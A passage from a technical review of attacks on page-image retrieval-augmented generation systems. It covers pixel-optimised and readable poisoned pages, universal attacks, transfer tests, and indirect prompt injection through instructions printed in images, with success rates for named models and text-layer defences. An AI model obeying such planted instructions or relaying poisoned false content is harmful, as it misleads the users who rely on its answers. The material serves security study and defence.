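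ColPali was much easier to fool in the experiment described in the previous section, where every page that Zhuang and colleagues optimised for ten known questions ranked first among about 1.2 million pages. Their attacker could make visible changes and didn't need to control an answer. Shereen and colleagues tightly limited changes to the page and also required it to control the answer, so comparing the two experiments can't show which requirement made retrieval harder.

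The starting page also seems to matter more here. Zhuang and colleagues found almost no difference between starting pages, but only some of the five pages in these tests ranked first. This may be because the attacker's small budget allows only small changes to the original picture.

On the ESG collection, every poisoned page ranked first with all three retrievers, even though the collection is larger. The number of competing pages may matter less than how well the best one matches the query. ColPali placed the relevant page in its top five for 81% of ESG queries with their original wording, compared with 95% of reworded queries about AI, so the poisoned pages may have faced weaker competition on the ESG collection.

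### What the answer score measures

A retrieved page still has to change the answer. Shereen and colleagues measure this by turning the generator's reply and the attacker's target answer into vectors and calculating their similarity. They use Jina-Embeddings-V3, a text embedding model that is not part of the systems under attack. A score of 1 means the generator gave the target answer word for word.

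This score, which the paper calls an attack success rate, is an average similarity, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of attacks worked.

A failed attack also doesn't score zero. If the false answer is "Generation was highest at 3 p.m." and the generator correctly replies "Generation was highest at noon," the attack has failed, but the two sentences still share a subject and most of their words. In the one-query test on the AI collection, failed attacks scored about 0.46, so a score near that level doesn't indicate partial success.

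In some tests the target answer is a refusal to reply, which has little in common with an ordinary answer, so failed attacks score about zero. A score of 0.46 would therefore mean something different in those tests.

Averages can also hide differences between individual pages. If three pages produce the false answer exactly and two fail with scores of 0.46, the mean is 0.78. Five pages that all come close without producing the exact answer could have the same mean. The paper also reports the highest score among the five pages, which at least shows whether any of them produced the false answer exactly.

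The next table gives the results for one targeted query on the ESG collection. The answer scores are means over five pages.

| Retriever | Page ranked first | Answer score, InternVL3 | Answer score, Qwen2.5-VL | Answer score, SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GME | 100% | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ColPali | 100% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In eight of the nine systems, at least one page made the generator reproduce the false answer word for word. The exception was ColPali with Qwen2.5-VL, where the highest score against the false answer was 0.82. Replies to untargeted queries scored only about 0.1, so the false answer did not spread to other topics.

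The pages made for ColPali always ranked first in this collection but usually failed to control the answer. Their mean scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. Three exact matches out of five would give a mean of at least 0.6, so probably no more than two pages succeeded completely in any system.

The way the two losses combine may explain this. A MaxSim score is a sum, so it can be many times larger than a cosine similarity, but the researchers used the same pair of weights for all three retrievers. With ColPali, the retrieval loss may therefore have far outweighed the answer loss in the updates. This is only a guess, but rebalancing the weights could test it. If it is right, these results understate what an attacker could do against ColPali.

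### The gap between a forced page and a real search

Shereen and colleagues measured the answer scores in the table by giving the poisoned page directly to the generator as its only page, so the scores don't describe what a user would have received. If a system's retriever misses the page in half of the runs, these scores overstate the attack's effect.

They also report some scores from the complete pipeline, with SmolVLM as the generator. Failed attacks in this test scored slightly below zero, which suggests that the target answer was a refusal. Each score is a mean over five pages that the attacker prepared for a system that returns one page.

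| Retriever | Page given directly to the generator | Page had to rank first |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GME | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| ColPali | 0.77 | −0.11 |

CLIP's score did not drop because it always returned the page. For GME, a mean of 0.56 would result if three of five pages ranked first and produced the exact target answer, while the other two failed with scores of about −0.1. In that case, an attacker would have succeeded about 60% of the time.

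With ColPali, even the best of the five pages scored −0.08, so the complete attack never worked. Most of these pages could produce the target answer when given directly to the generator, so retrieval was the main obstacle, and ColPali must have ranked few or none of them first. This is worse for the attacker than the 40–60% in the one-query test on the AI collection, which shows that results for the same model can vary greatly between tests.

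Altered pages prepared for a system that passes only one page to the generator no longer affected the answer when the system passed five, even if they were among the five. This was true for all three retrievers. An attacker can instead prepare a page for a system that passes five, as a later section on defences explains.

### Several questions at once

An attacker who wants to mislead people about a topic has to plan for more than one question. Shereen and colleagues tested five related queries, the first in the collection and its four nearest neighbours by embedding. The target for all five was a refusal to reply. In another test, they targeted the first two queries and gave each its own false answer.

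The following figures come from an earlier version of the paper and cover only SmolVLM. That version reported a first-place rate of 100% for ColPali with a single query, which the final version lowered to 40–60%, so the ColPali retrieval figures below are probably too high.

| Retriever | Five queries: page ranked first for | Five queries: answer score | Two queries: page ranked first for | Two queries: answer score |
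|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| GME | 3 of 5 | 1.00 | 1 of 2 | 1.00 |
| ColPali | 5 of 5 | 0.10 | 2 of 2 | 0.53 |

With GME, the page produced the answers the attacker wanted but ranked first for only about half of the queries, whereas with ColPali it ranked first every time but had little control over the answers. The ColPali attack scored 0.10 when the target was a refusal, which is close to complete failure, and 0.53 when the target was a false answer, which is not far above the 0.46 of failed attacks. The final ESG results show the same pattern for ColPali, so it is less likely to be a quirk of the earlier version.

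In the test with two answers, the same altered pixels led SmolVLM to give a different false answer to each question when the retriever was CLIP or GME. An attacker could in principle use a single page to tell a consistent false story across several questions, though two questions are too few to show how far this extends.

In the targeted tests of that earlier version, the page never ranked first for an untargeted query. The retrieval loss had worked as intended, and an employee searching for something else would have been unlikely to see the page as the top result. Making one page rank first for every query is much harder, and the attack largely failed to do this with ColPali and GME, as the next section explains.

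### How much the results can support

The one-query rates come from a single query and five starting pages, so a rate of 60% means three of the five pages ranked first. Even if the five pages count as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 15% to 95%. For five successes out of five, it runs from about 48% to 100%. Testing three generators gives 15 pages per retriever, but they all use the same query, so the extra pages don't show how well the attack would work on other questions.

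Some queries are probably much easier to attack than others. The altered page has to outscore the best matching page in the collection, which is easier when the collection barely covers the query. The difference between the AI and ESG results is consistent with this. Repeating the attack on all 100 queries in the AI collection, even with one starting page each, would give a much better estimate of the average success rate.

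The researchers also assume that the user types exactly the query the attacker prepared for. With ColPali, rewording the query reduced the rate at which the altered page ranked first from 60% to 20%, although the attack on CLIP and GME remained effective. The researchers did not test whether the altered pixels survive JPEG compression or watermarking.

The results therefore show that a barely visible change to one page can control both retrieval and the answer in a modern page-image system, but not how often such an attack would succeed.

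### Larger and newer models

Shereen and colleagues did not have the computing power to attack very large models. They conjecture that the attack would also succeed on those, because models with 256 million to 4 billion parameters showed "very similar vulnerability". The largest of these is only about 16 times the size of the smallest, and many organisations use generators with far more than 4 billion parameters.

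There is contrary evidence from text systems, at least for retrieval. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues covered in the previous section, the attack on the Qwen3 text retrievers became less successful as the models grew. Those attacks changed words and targeted unseen questions, so the result may not apply to attacks that change pixels and target known questions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that model size makes no difference.

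No one seems to have published a replication of the white-box experiments on larger models. The nearest later test is *Vis-Poison* (2026), which uses a newer retriever, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, with six generators and measures success through the complete pipeline. But its attacker inserts edited photographs instead of document pages and does not optimise pixels. The retriever is also about the same size as GME, so the study leaves the conjecture about larger models open.

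An attacker can't calculate the gradient of the answer loss through a commercial generator whose weights are secret, so the white-box attack is unavailable regardless of the model's size or how vulnerable it might be.

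## Why is it hard to make one page come up for every question?

A universal attack needs a page that outranks the best genuine page for whatever users ask. Shereen and colleagues tried to build one by treating every query as a target and aiming to make the system refuse to reply. They optimised each page on 80% of a collection's queries and tested it on the rest. The AI collection has 20 test queries and they used five starting pages, so each rate below comes from 100 searches. The ranges show how results varied across the three generators.

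| Retriever | Page ranked first | Page in top 5 | Answer score when given directly to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90–98% | 99–100% | 0.96–1.00 |
| GME | 0% | 13–19% | 0.99–1.00 |
| ColPali | 0% | 5–6% | 0.44–0.97 |

With CLIP, the attack did much more damage to a system that returns one page than to one that returns five. The share of queries for which CLIP ranked the relevant page first fell from 21% to between 2% and 4%. The share for which it ranked the relevant page in the top five fell from 44% to 43%, because the poisoned page took only one of the five places.

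The results on the ESG collection were similar. The page ranked first for 71–73% of queries with CLIP, 4–5% with ColPali and none with GME. For ColPali, that is two or three of the 55 queries, so its 0% rate on the AI collection doesn't mean the attack is impossible.

In a test of the complete pipeline, the universal page scored 0.98 with ColPali, which conflicts with the paper's other figures. To get that score, ColPali would have had to rank the page first almost every time. The paper doesn't explain the conflict. The rate was also zero when the researchers reworded the queries, so the 0.98 is probably the mistake.

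Controlling the answer was much easier than getting retrieved. A failed attack scores about zero when the target is a refusal, so most of the scores in the last column mean that the generator refused nearly every question. The lowest score, 0.44, was for ColPali with InternVL3. In this test the generator receives only the malicious page, and the same refusal can answer any question. To get retrieved, however, the page has to outrank a different genuine page for each question.

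### One vector can't be close to everything

A simple calculation shows why this is hard for a retriever that stores one vector per page. It is an idealised illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that every pair among $n$ queries has the same cosine similarity, $c$. The attacker's best choice is a page vector that points in the average direction of the queries. Its similarity to each query is:

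$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

The sum of the $n$ query vectors has squared length $n+n(n-1)c$, because each vector contributes 1 and each ordered pair of different vectors contributes $c$. A page's average similarity to the queries is the dot product of its vector with this sum, divided by $n$. This average can't exceed the length of the sum divided by $n$, which is $s$, so no page can score above $s$ on every query.

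| Queries targeted | Unrelated queries (c = 0) | Somewhat similar (c = 0.3) | Very similar (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Suppose the relevant page for each query scores 0.6. A poisoned page can outscore the relevant pages for two unrelated queries, but not for five. If the queries are somewhat similar, it can do so for five but not for 100, and if they are very similar, it can do so for all 100.

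As the number of queries grows, $s$ falls towards $\sqrt{c}$, so one page can win for every question only if $\sqrt{c}$ exceeds the genuine pages' scores. This can happen if the retriever gives all queries similar vectors or matches queries poorly to their correct pages. Real similarities vary from query to query, so a page may win for some questions and lose for others.

Shereen and colleagues' results on the AI collection follow the expected pattern. The table shows how often the poisoned page ranked first as the attacker targeted more queries.

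| Queries targeted | CLIP | GME | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| 2, unrelated | 100% | 40–50% | 50–60% |
| 5, related | 80–88% | 20–24% | 12–20% |
| All | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |

These final figures replace the earlier version's rates for two and five queries. The last row is a harder test because the attacker had not seen the test queries.

Work on text retrievers suggests that the geometry of the embedding space is a bigger obstacle than producing the right document. Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect attack by using the average query vector itself as the inserted document. With ten passages targeting questions about one concept, their real attack achieved most of the simulated attack's success, so better-written passages would have gained little. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, one passage aimed at questions on all subjects reached the top 10 for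 0% of test queries. With 100 passages, each aimed at a different group of questions, the rate was 5–20% for most models.

### Why CLIP is so easy to attack

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image and text encoders put their vectors in separate regions of the shared space, a separation they called the modality gap. Each region is also narrow, with an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between two captions and 0.47 between two images. By the formula, a vector at the centre of the text region would have an average similarity of about 0.71 to the captions.

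The vectors of genuine images stay in the image region, some distance from the text region, so even an image that matches a caption well gets a fairly low score. An attacker can alter an image so that its vector moves towards the text region and is closer to most queries than their correct images are.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured this in ImageBind, a model that handles images, text, audio and other inputs:

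- Two captions had an average similarity of 0.219, which by the formula limits an attacker to about 0.47.
- The actual centre of the captions had an average similarity of 0.454 to them.
- Images had an average similarity of only 0.311 to their own captions.
- An altered image reached 0.392, which is short of the centre but higher than the typical correct match.

The researchers optimised each altered image on 100 captions. It then ranked first for 85% of 25,000 captions in a collection of 5,000 photographs. On two versions of CLIP, the rates were 84% and 98%. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of Shereen and colleagues.

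They also attacked searches in which the query is an image, so there is no gap between query and collection. The altered image ranked first for only 4–6% of queries on the two models that were best at finding the right image, and for 13–20% on the two that were worst. This fits the idea that both the gap and weak genuine matches help the attacker. But the image searches used a different collection, with only 200 bird pictures, and the researchers present the role of the gap as a conjecture.

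GME and ColPali seem to lack this weakness. Shereen and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of queries and pages from the AI collection. CLIP's queries and pages formed separate clusters, while those of GME and ColPali were mixed together. Shereen and colleagues suggest that no single region in these two models lies close to all the queries. The maps are weak evidence, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances. Better evidence would come from measuring how similar GME's queries are to one another and to their correct pages, since the formula depends on those two similarities.

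The models' design may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two encoders that start out in different regions and to a training method that keeps them apart. GME and ColPali instead pass queries and pages through the same language model. The cause is still disputed, though. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes experiments in which the gap did not depend on how the encoders started out.

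Closing the modality gap may not be a simple fix for CLIP. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several studies in which a smaller gap did not always improve the model's performance. A shared language model doesn't guarantee safety either, since the universal attack by Zhuang and colleagues still worked fairly often on DSE, which has one.

### Does MaxSim protect ColPali?

The formula doesn't apply to ColPali, which keeps many vectors per page. In principle, having more vectors should help the attacker. A single vector can have a similarity of at most 0.71 to both of two unrelated query tokens at once, but two patches could each match one token perfectly. Different patches could also match different questions, since MaxSim counts only the best-matching patch for each query token.

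Work on text retrieval gives some support for this. ColBERT, which also uses MaxSim, stores a vector for every token, so longer passages have more vectors. When Zhong and colleagues lengthened their passages from 50 to 250 tokens, the success rate on ColBERT with ten passages rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. On a version of Contriever, which stores one vector per passage, going from 20 to 100 tokens brought no improvement. But a single passage still almost never succeeded on ColBERT, so the extra vectors did not make a one-document universal attack practical.

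Shereen and colleagues tested the role of MaxSim by replacing it with other ways of scoring ColPali's vectors:

| Scoring method | How it works | Universal page ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSim | Takes the best patch for each query token | 0% |
| Average similarity | Averages over all patches | 25% |
| Softmax | Averages over all patches but gives better matches more weight | 15% |
| Averaged embeddings | Averages the vectors first, then compares one query vector with one page vector | 5% |

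MaxSim seems to make the attack harder. One possible reason is that the gradient for each query token passes through only the best-matching patch, so the attacker gets no information about how to improve the others. With averaging, every patch contributes to the gradient. The patch vectors also depend on one another, so the attacker can't set each one separately.

MaxSim explains only part of ColPali's resistance. Even when average similarity replaced it, the malicious page failed to rank first for 75% of queries. When ColPali's embeddings were averaged, which makes it work much like a single-vector retriever, the attack succeeded only 5% of the time. The attack never succeeded against GME, which doesn't use MaxSim.

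The evidence is also limited. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests one page and 20 test queries, so 25% would be five queries and 5% would be one. Changing the score may also have made genuine pages easier to outrank, since ColPali's developers trained it for MaxSim. The ablation reports only the poisoned page's success rate, so it can't distinguish this effect from a stronger attack.

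### Why did another attack on ColPali succeed?

The 26.4% top-10 rate that Zhuang and colleagues reached on ColPali seems to contradict these results, especially as Shereen and colleagues used a far smaller collection. The two attacks differed in many ways:

| | Zhuang and colleagues | Shereen and colleagues, AI collection |
|---|---|---|
| ColPali version | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Largest change to a pixel | Any valid colour | 8/255 |
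| Aim of the optimisation | Retrieval only | Retrieval and a chosen answer |
| Queries used to make the page | About 30,000 | 80 |
| Queries used to test it | 3,610 | 20 |
| Ranked first | 10.3% | 0% |
| Top 5 | 20.5% | 5–6% |

The results seem to conflict partly because one is a top-10 rate and the other is a first-place rate. The gap is smaller when both use the same cut-off, but it doesn't disappear.

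The choice of documents and questions probably accounts for much of the rest. One of the ViDoRe collections on which Zhuang and colleagues tested their Wikipedia page appears to be the AI collection that Shereen and colleagues used. There, the page entered ColPali's top five for 12% of queries with the direct method and for 6% with the noise method, and the 6% is about the same as Shereen and colleagues' result. These rates come from one starting page and about 100 queries, so even the difference between 12% and 5–6% could be partly chance.

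The pixel limit is a likely reason for any remaining difference, but neither study isolated its effect on ColPali. Zhuang and colleagues tested a weaker version of their universal attack, but they restricted how many pixels changed at each step, not how much each pixel could change. Shereen and colleagues varied the perturbation budget only with CLIP.

Neither study tested the other differences separately. The answer loss may have changed the pixels in ways that made retrieval worse, and 80 queries may be too few for a model without a modality gap, even though 100 captions were enough for ImageBind. Zhuang and colleagues also ran 12 times as many update steps. Repeating the attack on one version of ColPali, first without the pixel limit and then without the answer loss, would show which of the two matters more.

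So far, the zero result for ColPali applies to attacks where the page must look almost unchanged and control the answer. An attacker who accepts visible damage to the page and only wants to clutter the search results can expect to do better.

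## What can an attacker achieve with a readable page and no access to the models?

An attacker can write a poisoned page without knowing anything about the retriever or the generator. In the energy example, they could make a slide with the heading "Which hour had the highest generation in 2019?" and the answer "3 p.m." in large type below it. They don't need gradients, because both models can read text in images. The printed words match the query, so the retriever scores the page highly, and the page gives the generator a direct answer.

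Attackers on text-based RAG also copy the expected question into the poisoned document. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CamoDocs* that this makes the documents easy to filter. However, the filter needs a transcript, which a page-image index normally lacks.

### False content, instructions and hidden changes

A poisoned page can mislead a generator in three ways:

- **False content** states or shows something untrue, such as a bar chart whose tallest bar stands over the wrong hour. The generator does its normal job and reports what is on the page.
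- **A visible instruction** addresses the model, such as a line at the foot of the page asking it to end every answer with the word "sunflower". This works only if the model treats words in a document as a command. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection.
- **Hidden pixel changes** carry no message that a person can read. An ordinary contents page might make the generator reply "sunflower" because an attacker has slightly shifted its colours.

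A developer can train a model to ignore commands in documents, but this training can't remove the risk from false content, because a model that ignored the facts in documents would be useless for RAG.

### Hidden changes rarely work on other models

Altered images often work on image classifiers other than the one the attacker optimised them for. Shereen and colleagues used the one-question attack on the AI collection to test whether pages optimised on substitute models also work on other page-image systems. They also asked two image generators, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5, to draw a poisoned page. As before, they measured answer scores by giving the page directly to the generator, and failed attacks scored about 0.46.

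| How the attacker made the page | Ranked first | Mean answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels optimised on a different retriever and generator | 0% | 0.46 |
| Pixels optimised on several models, target excluded | 0% | 0.47 |
| Pixels optimised on several models, target included | 0–100% | 0.47–0.81 |
| Pixels optimised on the right retriever, wrong generator | 76% | 0.45 |
| Pixels optimised on the wrong retriever, right generator | 0% | 0.85 |
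| Gemini-2.5-Flash drew the page | 60–100% | 0.40–0.55 |
| GPT-5 drew the page | 20–40% | 0.63–0.88 |

When both substitute models differed from the target, the page never entered the top five. Each half of the attack worked only on the model the attacker optimised it for. When only the retriever matched, the page ranked first 76% of the time, the same as the white-box average, but had no effect on the answer. When only the generator matched, the page could usually control the answer but never ranked first.

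An attacker can guess which models the system might use and optimise a page on that set, but this helps only if the set includes the target, and not always then. Pages optimised on a set that included the target ranked first in every run on CLIP, 40% of runs on ColPali and no runs on GME.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, found much the same with newer generators. They optimised document images on three small open-weight models, with no limit on how far the pixels could change. The images never worked on any of six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They failed even on larger models from the same families as the three small ones. Another transfer method succeeded in at most 10% of cases on the commercial models.

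Chen and colleagues suggest that the size of the output explains the difference from classifiers. An attacker only has to change the label a classifier gives an image, but here the attacker has to make the model produce an exact sequence of words. Their attacks required the model to reveal private details or issue a precise command to a software tool, which is more demanding than giving a short false answer. Still, together with Shereen and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that hidden changes pose little risk to an organisation whose models the attacker can't identify or obtain.

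### Pages that an image generator draws

The pages from Gemini and GPT-5 worked better, but neither set did well at both ranking first and changing the answer. Gemini's pages ranked first in all five runs with CLIP and GME and in three of five with ColPali, but their answer scores were close to those of failed attacks, and the highest score for any page was 0.72. GPT-5's pages ranked first in only two of five runs with CLIP and GME and in one with ColPali. They had more effect on the answers, and at least one made SmolVLM give the false answer word for word.

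Shereen and colleagues attribute this partial success to the text printed on the pages. They don't explain why the two sets differ. Gemini may have displayed the question more prominently than the false answer, but this is a guess.

The answer score is harder to interpret here than for the white-box attack. Optimised pixels push the generator towards one exact sentence, whereas a readable page lets the wording vary. "Generation peaked at 3 p.m." and "The highest hour was 3 p.m." make the same false claim, but the first would score below 1 if the second were the target. Some middling scores could therefore be complete successes. Shereen and colleagues present a Gemini page that scored 0.70 as a successful example. Counting the replies that contained the false claim would have shown how often the attack succeeded.

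There is also no success rate for these pages through the complete pipeline, and multiplying the table's two columns wouldn't give one, because the pages that rank well may not be the ones that mislead. In a system that returns one page, GPT-5's pages could have worked in at most two of five runs with CLIP or GME and one of five with ColPali.

The test wasn't strictly black-box either, because the request to the image generator named the target retriever, the target generator and the document collection. An image generator can't calculate gradients through those models, so the names probably made little difference, but the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect.

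The paper's introduction and conclusion describe black-box attacks as successful in the targeted setting, but its results section describes them as "not effective". In the reported results, pixel changes fail without the right models, while readable pages sometimes succeed.

Readable pages did better in another test, where a single page targeted two unrelated questions with a different false answer for each. The table compares GPT-5's pages with white-box pages on the two modern retrievers.

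| Retriever | Page | Ranked first | Top 5 | Mean answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColPali | White-box | 50–60% | 70–80% | 0.57–0.66 |
| ColPali | GPT-5 | 50% | 100% | 0.71–0.85 |
| GME | White-box | 40–50% | 60–70% | 0.77–0.89 |
| GME | GPT-5 | 50% | 60% | 0.73–0.83 |

With ColPali, a page that anyone could request from a chatbot did about as well at retrieval as a page made with both models' weights, and it influenced the answers more. The white-box attacker's one remaining advantage is that their page looks like an ordinary document. A page that answers two unrelated questions wrongly in large type would look odd to anyone who opened it.

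Readable pages failed almost completely when the goal was to make the system refuse to reply. When they targeted five related questions, they ranked first 1% of the time and had no effect on the answers. When they targeted all questions, they never ranked first. The answers may have been unaffected because a refusal requires the generator to stop doing what the user asked, whereas it can give a false answer by repeating what is on the page. A printed sentence may not be enough to make it refuse.

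Shereen and colleagues drew only a few pages for each test. A real attacker could generate dozens and keep the best, or typeset a page in a word processor so that every word is legible. The published rates are therefore a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

### Do current generators obey instructions in pictures?

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as typed text and one as a picture of text. For example, one might be to reply in French and the other to reply in German. The models nearly always followed either instruction when it appeared alone. When both appeared, the models followed the typed one between two and 300 times as often as the pictured one.

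The researchers then hid malicious instructions in documents such as emails and gave each document to ten models, first as text and then as a picture. They counted an attack as successful if the model tried to use a software tool as the attacker wanted. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Attack success, document as text | Attack success, document as picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
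| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96% | 59% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 64% |

A generator is therefore less likely to follow instructions in a poisoned document if it receives the page as an image instead of extracted text. This security advantage varies greatly between vendors, and a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.3 would still be seriously vulnerable.

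Zhang and colleagues think this protection comes from training. Developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with typed examples, while pictures appear in training as things to describe. As evidence, they found little difference between text and pictures in models that had not yet had instruction training. Further training on harmless instructions in pictures also weakened the protection. A vendor that trains a model to act on what is on a screen might weaken it by accident.

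The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote only text, which the defender turned into a plain black-on-white image. Someone who poisons a page-image index controls the whole image, including its layout and text size. Zhang and colleagues say their method offers no protection against attacks designed as images.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, used a setting closer to document search. They took 191 documents with questions and inserted one of three instructions: to add a marker after the answer, to reformat the answer, or to replace it with a fixed phrase. In the system prompt, they warned all six models not to trust the document, which many deployed systems may not do.

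Pictures again reduced obedience, but the type of instruction mattered:

- Claude Haiku 5.5 never obeyed an instruction in a picture.
- GPT-5-nano replaced its answer about 1% of the time and never obeyed the other two instructions.
- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added the marker in 47% of cases and reformatted the answer in 60%, but almost never replaced it.
- Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, rarely added the marker (5%) but replaced its answer 78% of the time.

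Replacement is the closest of the three to a poisoned page that controls the answer. Qwen would have looked safe in a test that used only the marker.

Presentation also changed the results. When Liu and colleagues put the instruction on its own page and had it refer to the user's question, Qwen added the requested marker in more than half of cases. This setup is more realistic, because a RAG attacker usually inserts a whole page and targets a known question. Larger type and higher resolution also made Qwen more likely to replace its answer. When the attacker could try eight versions of an instruction, Qwen and Gemini lost most of their protection against adding the marker and reformatting, but GPT-5-nano did not.

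Attacks often failed even though the model could read the instructions. Gemini could copy out more than 90% of the marker and formatting instructions but followed far fewer. GPT-5-nano copied out more than half and followed none.

Qwen's compliance with the marker and formatting instructions rose from 1% to 42% when Liu and colleagues replaced the page images with OCR text. An operator who runs OCR to inspect pages should therefore be careful about passing the transcript to the generator.

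### Attackers who can practise

A low success rate for fixed instructions can understate the risk. Chen and colleagues found that plain visible instructions on document images made the three commercial models issue the attacker's command in 0–18% of cases. When an automated attacker could see the model's replies and keep rewording the instruction, the rate rose to 47% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates for leaking private details were 90% or higher.

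The attacker in this test could make up to 1,600 attempts per target. An employee with access to a company's search system might manage something similar. An outsider who plants a page on a website gets no replies to learn from, but could practise on a commercial model themselves. Of the instructions that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 43% also worked unchanged on GPT-5.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hidden pixel changes transfer far less well, presumably because the models have different weights, even though they share a language.

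Better reading may not make models safer. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested models that plan actions or edit images, and found that those that perceived more also responded more to text in the scene, whether it was helpful or misleading. The results for Claude and GPT models show that a model can read text well without obeying it, so training probably matters more than reading ability. None of these tests covered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the flagship models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

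### False pictures can override what a model knows

Resistance to instructions doesn't protect a generator from false content. The largest recent test of false content in pictures is *Vis-Poison*, which edits a relevant photograph so that it supports a wrong answer. For a question about what Rembrandt holds in a self-portrait, for example, the edited picture shows a sword instead of a book. One model plans the edit, a second makes it, and the first then checks whether the picture supports the false answer. About 73% of edits passed this check on the first attempt, and the success rates cover only those edits.

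The researchers placed each edited photograph in a collection of up to 30,000 others, from which the retriever returned one picture. The attacker had no access to the models, but the complete attack, from retrieval to false answer, succeeded in 40–65% of cases across two types of search and six generators. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (41–62%) and GPT-5.4 (41–63%) were about as vulnerable as the open-weight models.

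These rates count answers that mean the same as the false one, so they are easier to interpret than Shereen and colleagues' similarity scores. An AI model judged the answers, and its judgements agreed closely with people's on a sample of 120.

The edited photograph changed the generators' answers to the false one for an average of 62% of the questions they had answered correctly without any picture. This is partly by design, since the prompt instructed them to answer from the retrieved image. Most RAG systems use a similar instruction, because they exist to supply facts that the model lacks or gets wrong.

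But the pictures were very different from document pages. The originals came from WebQA, a set of questions about photographs, and showed subjects such as birds, buildings, paintings and coins. The surrounding collections, COCO and Flickr30k, consist of everyday photographs. As the paper describes the set-up, the collection did not include the unedited original, so a picture of the right painting or bird would have had little competition. In a company archive, the genuine page would normally be present and compete for the top rank. The 40–65% range is therefore not an estimate for page-image systems.

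The attack also changes lettering within photographs, such as the name on a shop sign, but leaves captions and other attached text alone. This is one of its nine types of edit, and it accounts for 8% of the edited pictures and one in nine of those in the tests.

When the researchers gave the edited picture directly to the generator, it produced the false answer for 79% of the changes to signs, compared with 54–59% of changes to layout, number, scene or shape. If the same pattern holds for documents, an attacker who wants to falsify the energy chart might do better to change a printed label than the height of a bar.

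*VisualTrust* (2026) summarises several studies in which vision-language models relied too heavily on text when it contradicted an image. If this holds for document pages, an attacker may not need to redraw a chart, because a false sentence beside it could be enough. A direct test would give current generators a false page together with the genuine one and measure which page their answers follow.

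## What can a defender inspect in a text layer, and what can a text layer hide?

A program can easily catch a poisoned page that repeats the user's question, but only if it has the page's text. Attackers can also hide words in the extracted text that nobody looking at the page would see. Turning the page into an image removes most of these words, so an organisation that switches to page images prevents some attacks but loses the checks that need text.

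### What extracted text makes possible

Suppose someone uploads a new energy report to a company archive. If the system extracts the text, the defender has several ways to check it:

- Keyword and pattern search finds known phrases, or strings with a known form, such as web addresses.
- An instruction classifier is a model that recognises text addressed to an AI system, such as a request to disregard earlier instructions.
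- A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model gives a very low probability.
- Duplicate and version comparison finds copies of a document and lists what changed between versions. If the new report says "3 p.m." where the old one said "noon", the comparison shows it.
- Clustering groups documents with similar vectors. An attacker who inserts ten passages about one question tends to produce ten vectors that lie close together.
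- In a human review, a person reads the exact string that the generator will receive.

Keyword search has already exposed one real case of hidden text. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the public archive arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that web searches for phrases such as "give a positive review" found 18 such manuscripts. The searches worked because the search engine had indexed the manuscripts' text, but they would have missed instructions worded differently.

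Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n\mid x_{<n})\Big)$$

Here $x_n$ is the n-th token, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, and if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000, it is 5,000. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and the gibberish that HotFlip tends to produce should have high perplexity.

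Most of these checks have no direct counterpart for a vector computed from pixels, because the vector has no phrases to search, tokens to score or sentences to compare. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Walking the Embedding Space* that current instruction classifiers and perplexity filters work on text and do not examine an image's pixels.

Clustering still works on screenshots because it needs only vectors. A defender can also search for page vectors that nearly match, but can't tell from a match which number on the page has changed. Human review still partly works, because a reviewer can open the image that the generator will receive, but the reviewer may not notice small pixel changes. With text, a program can display every character in the string.

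### How well do the text checks work?

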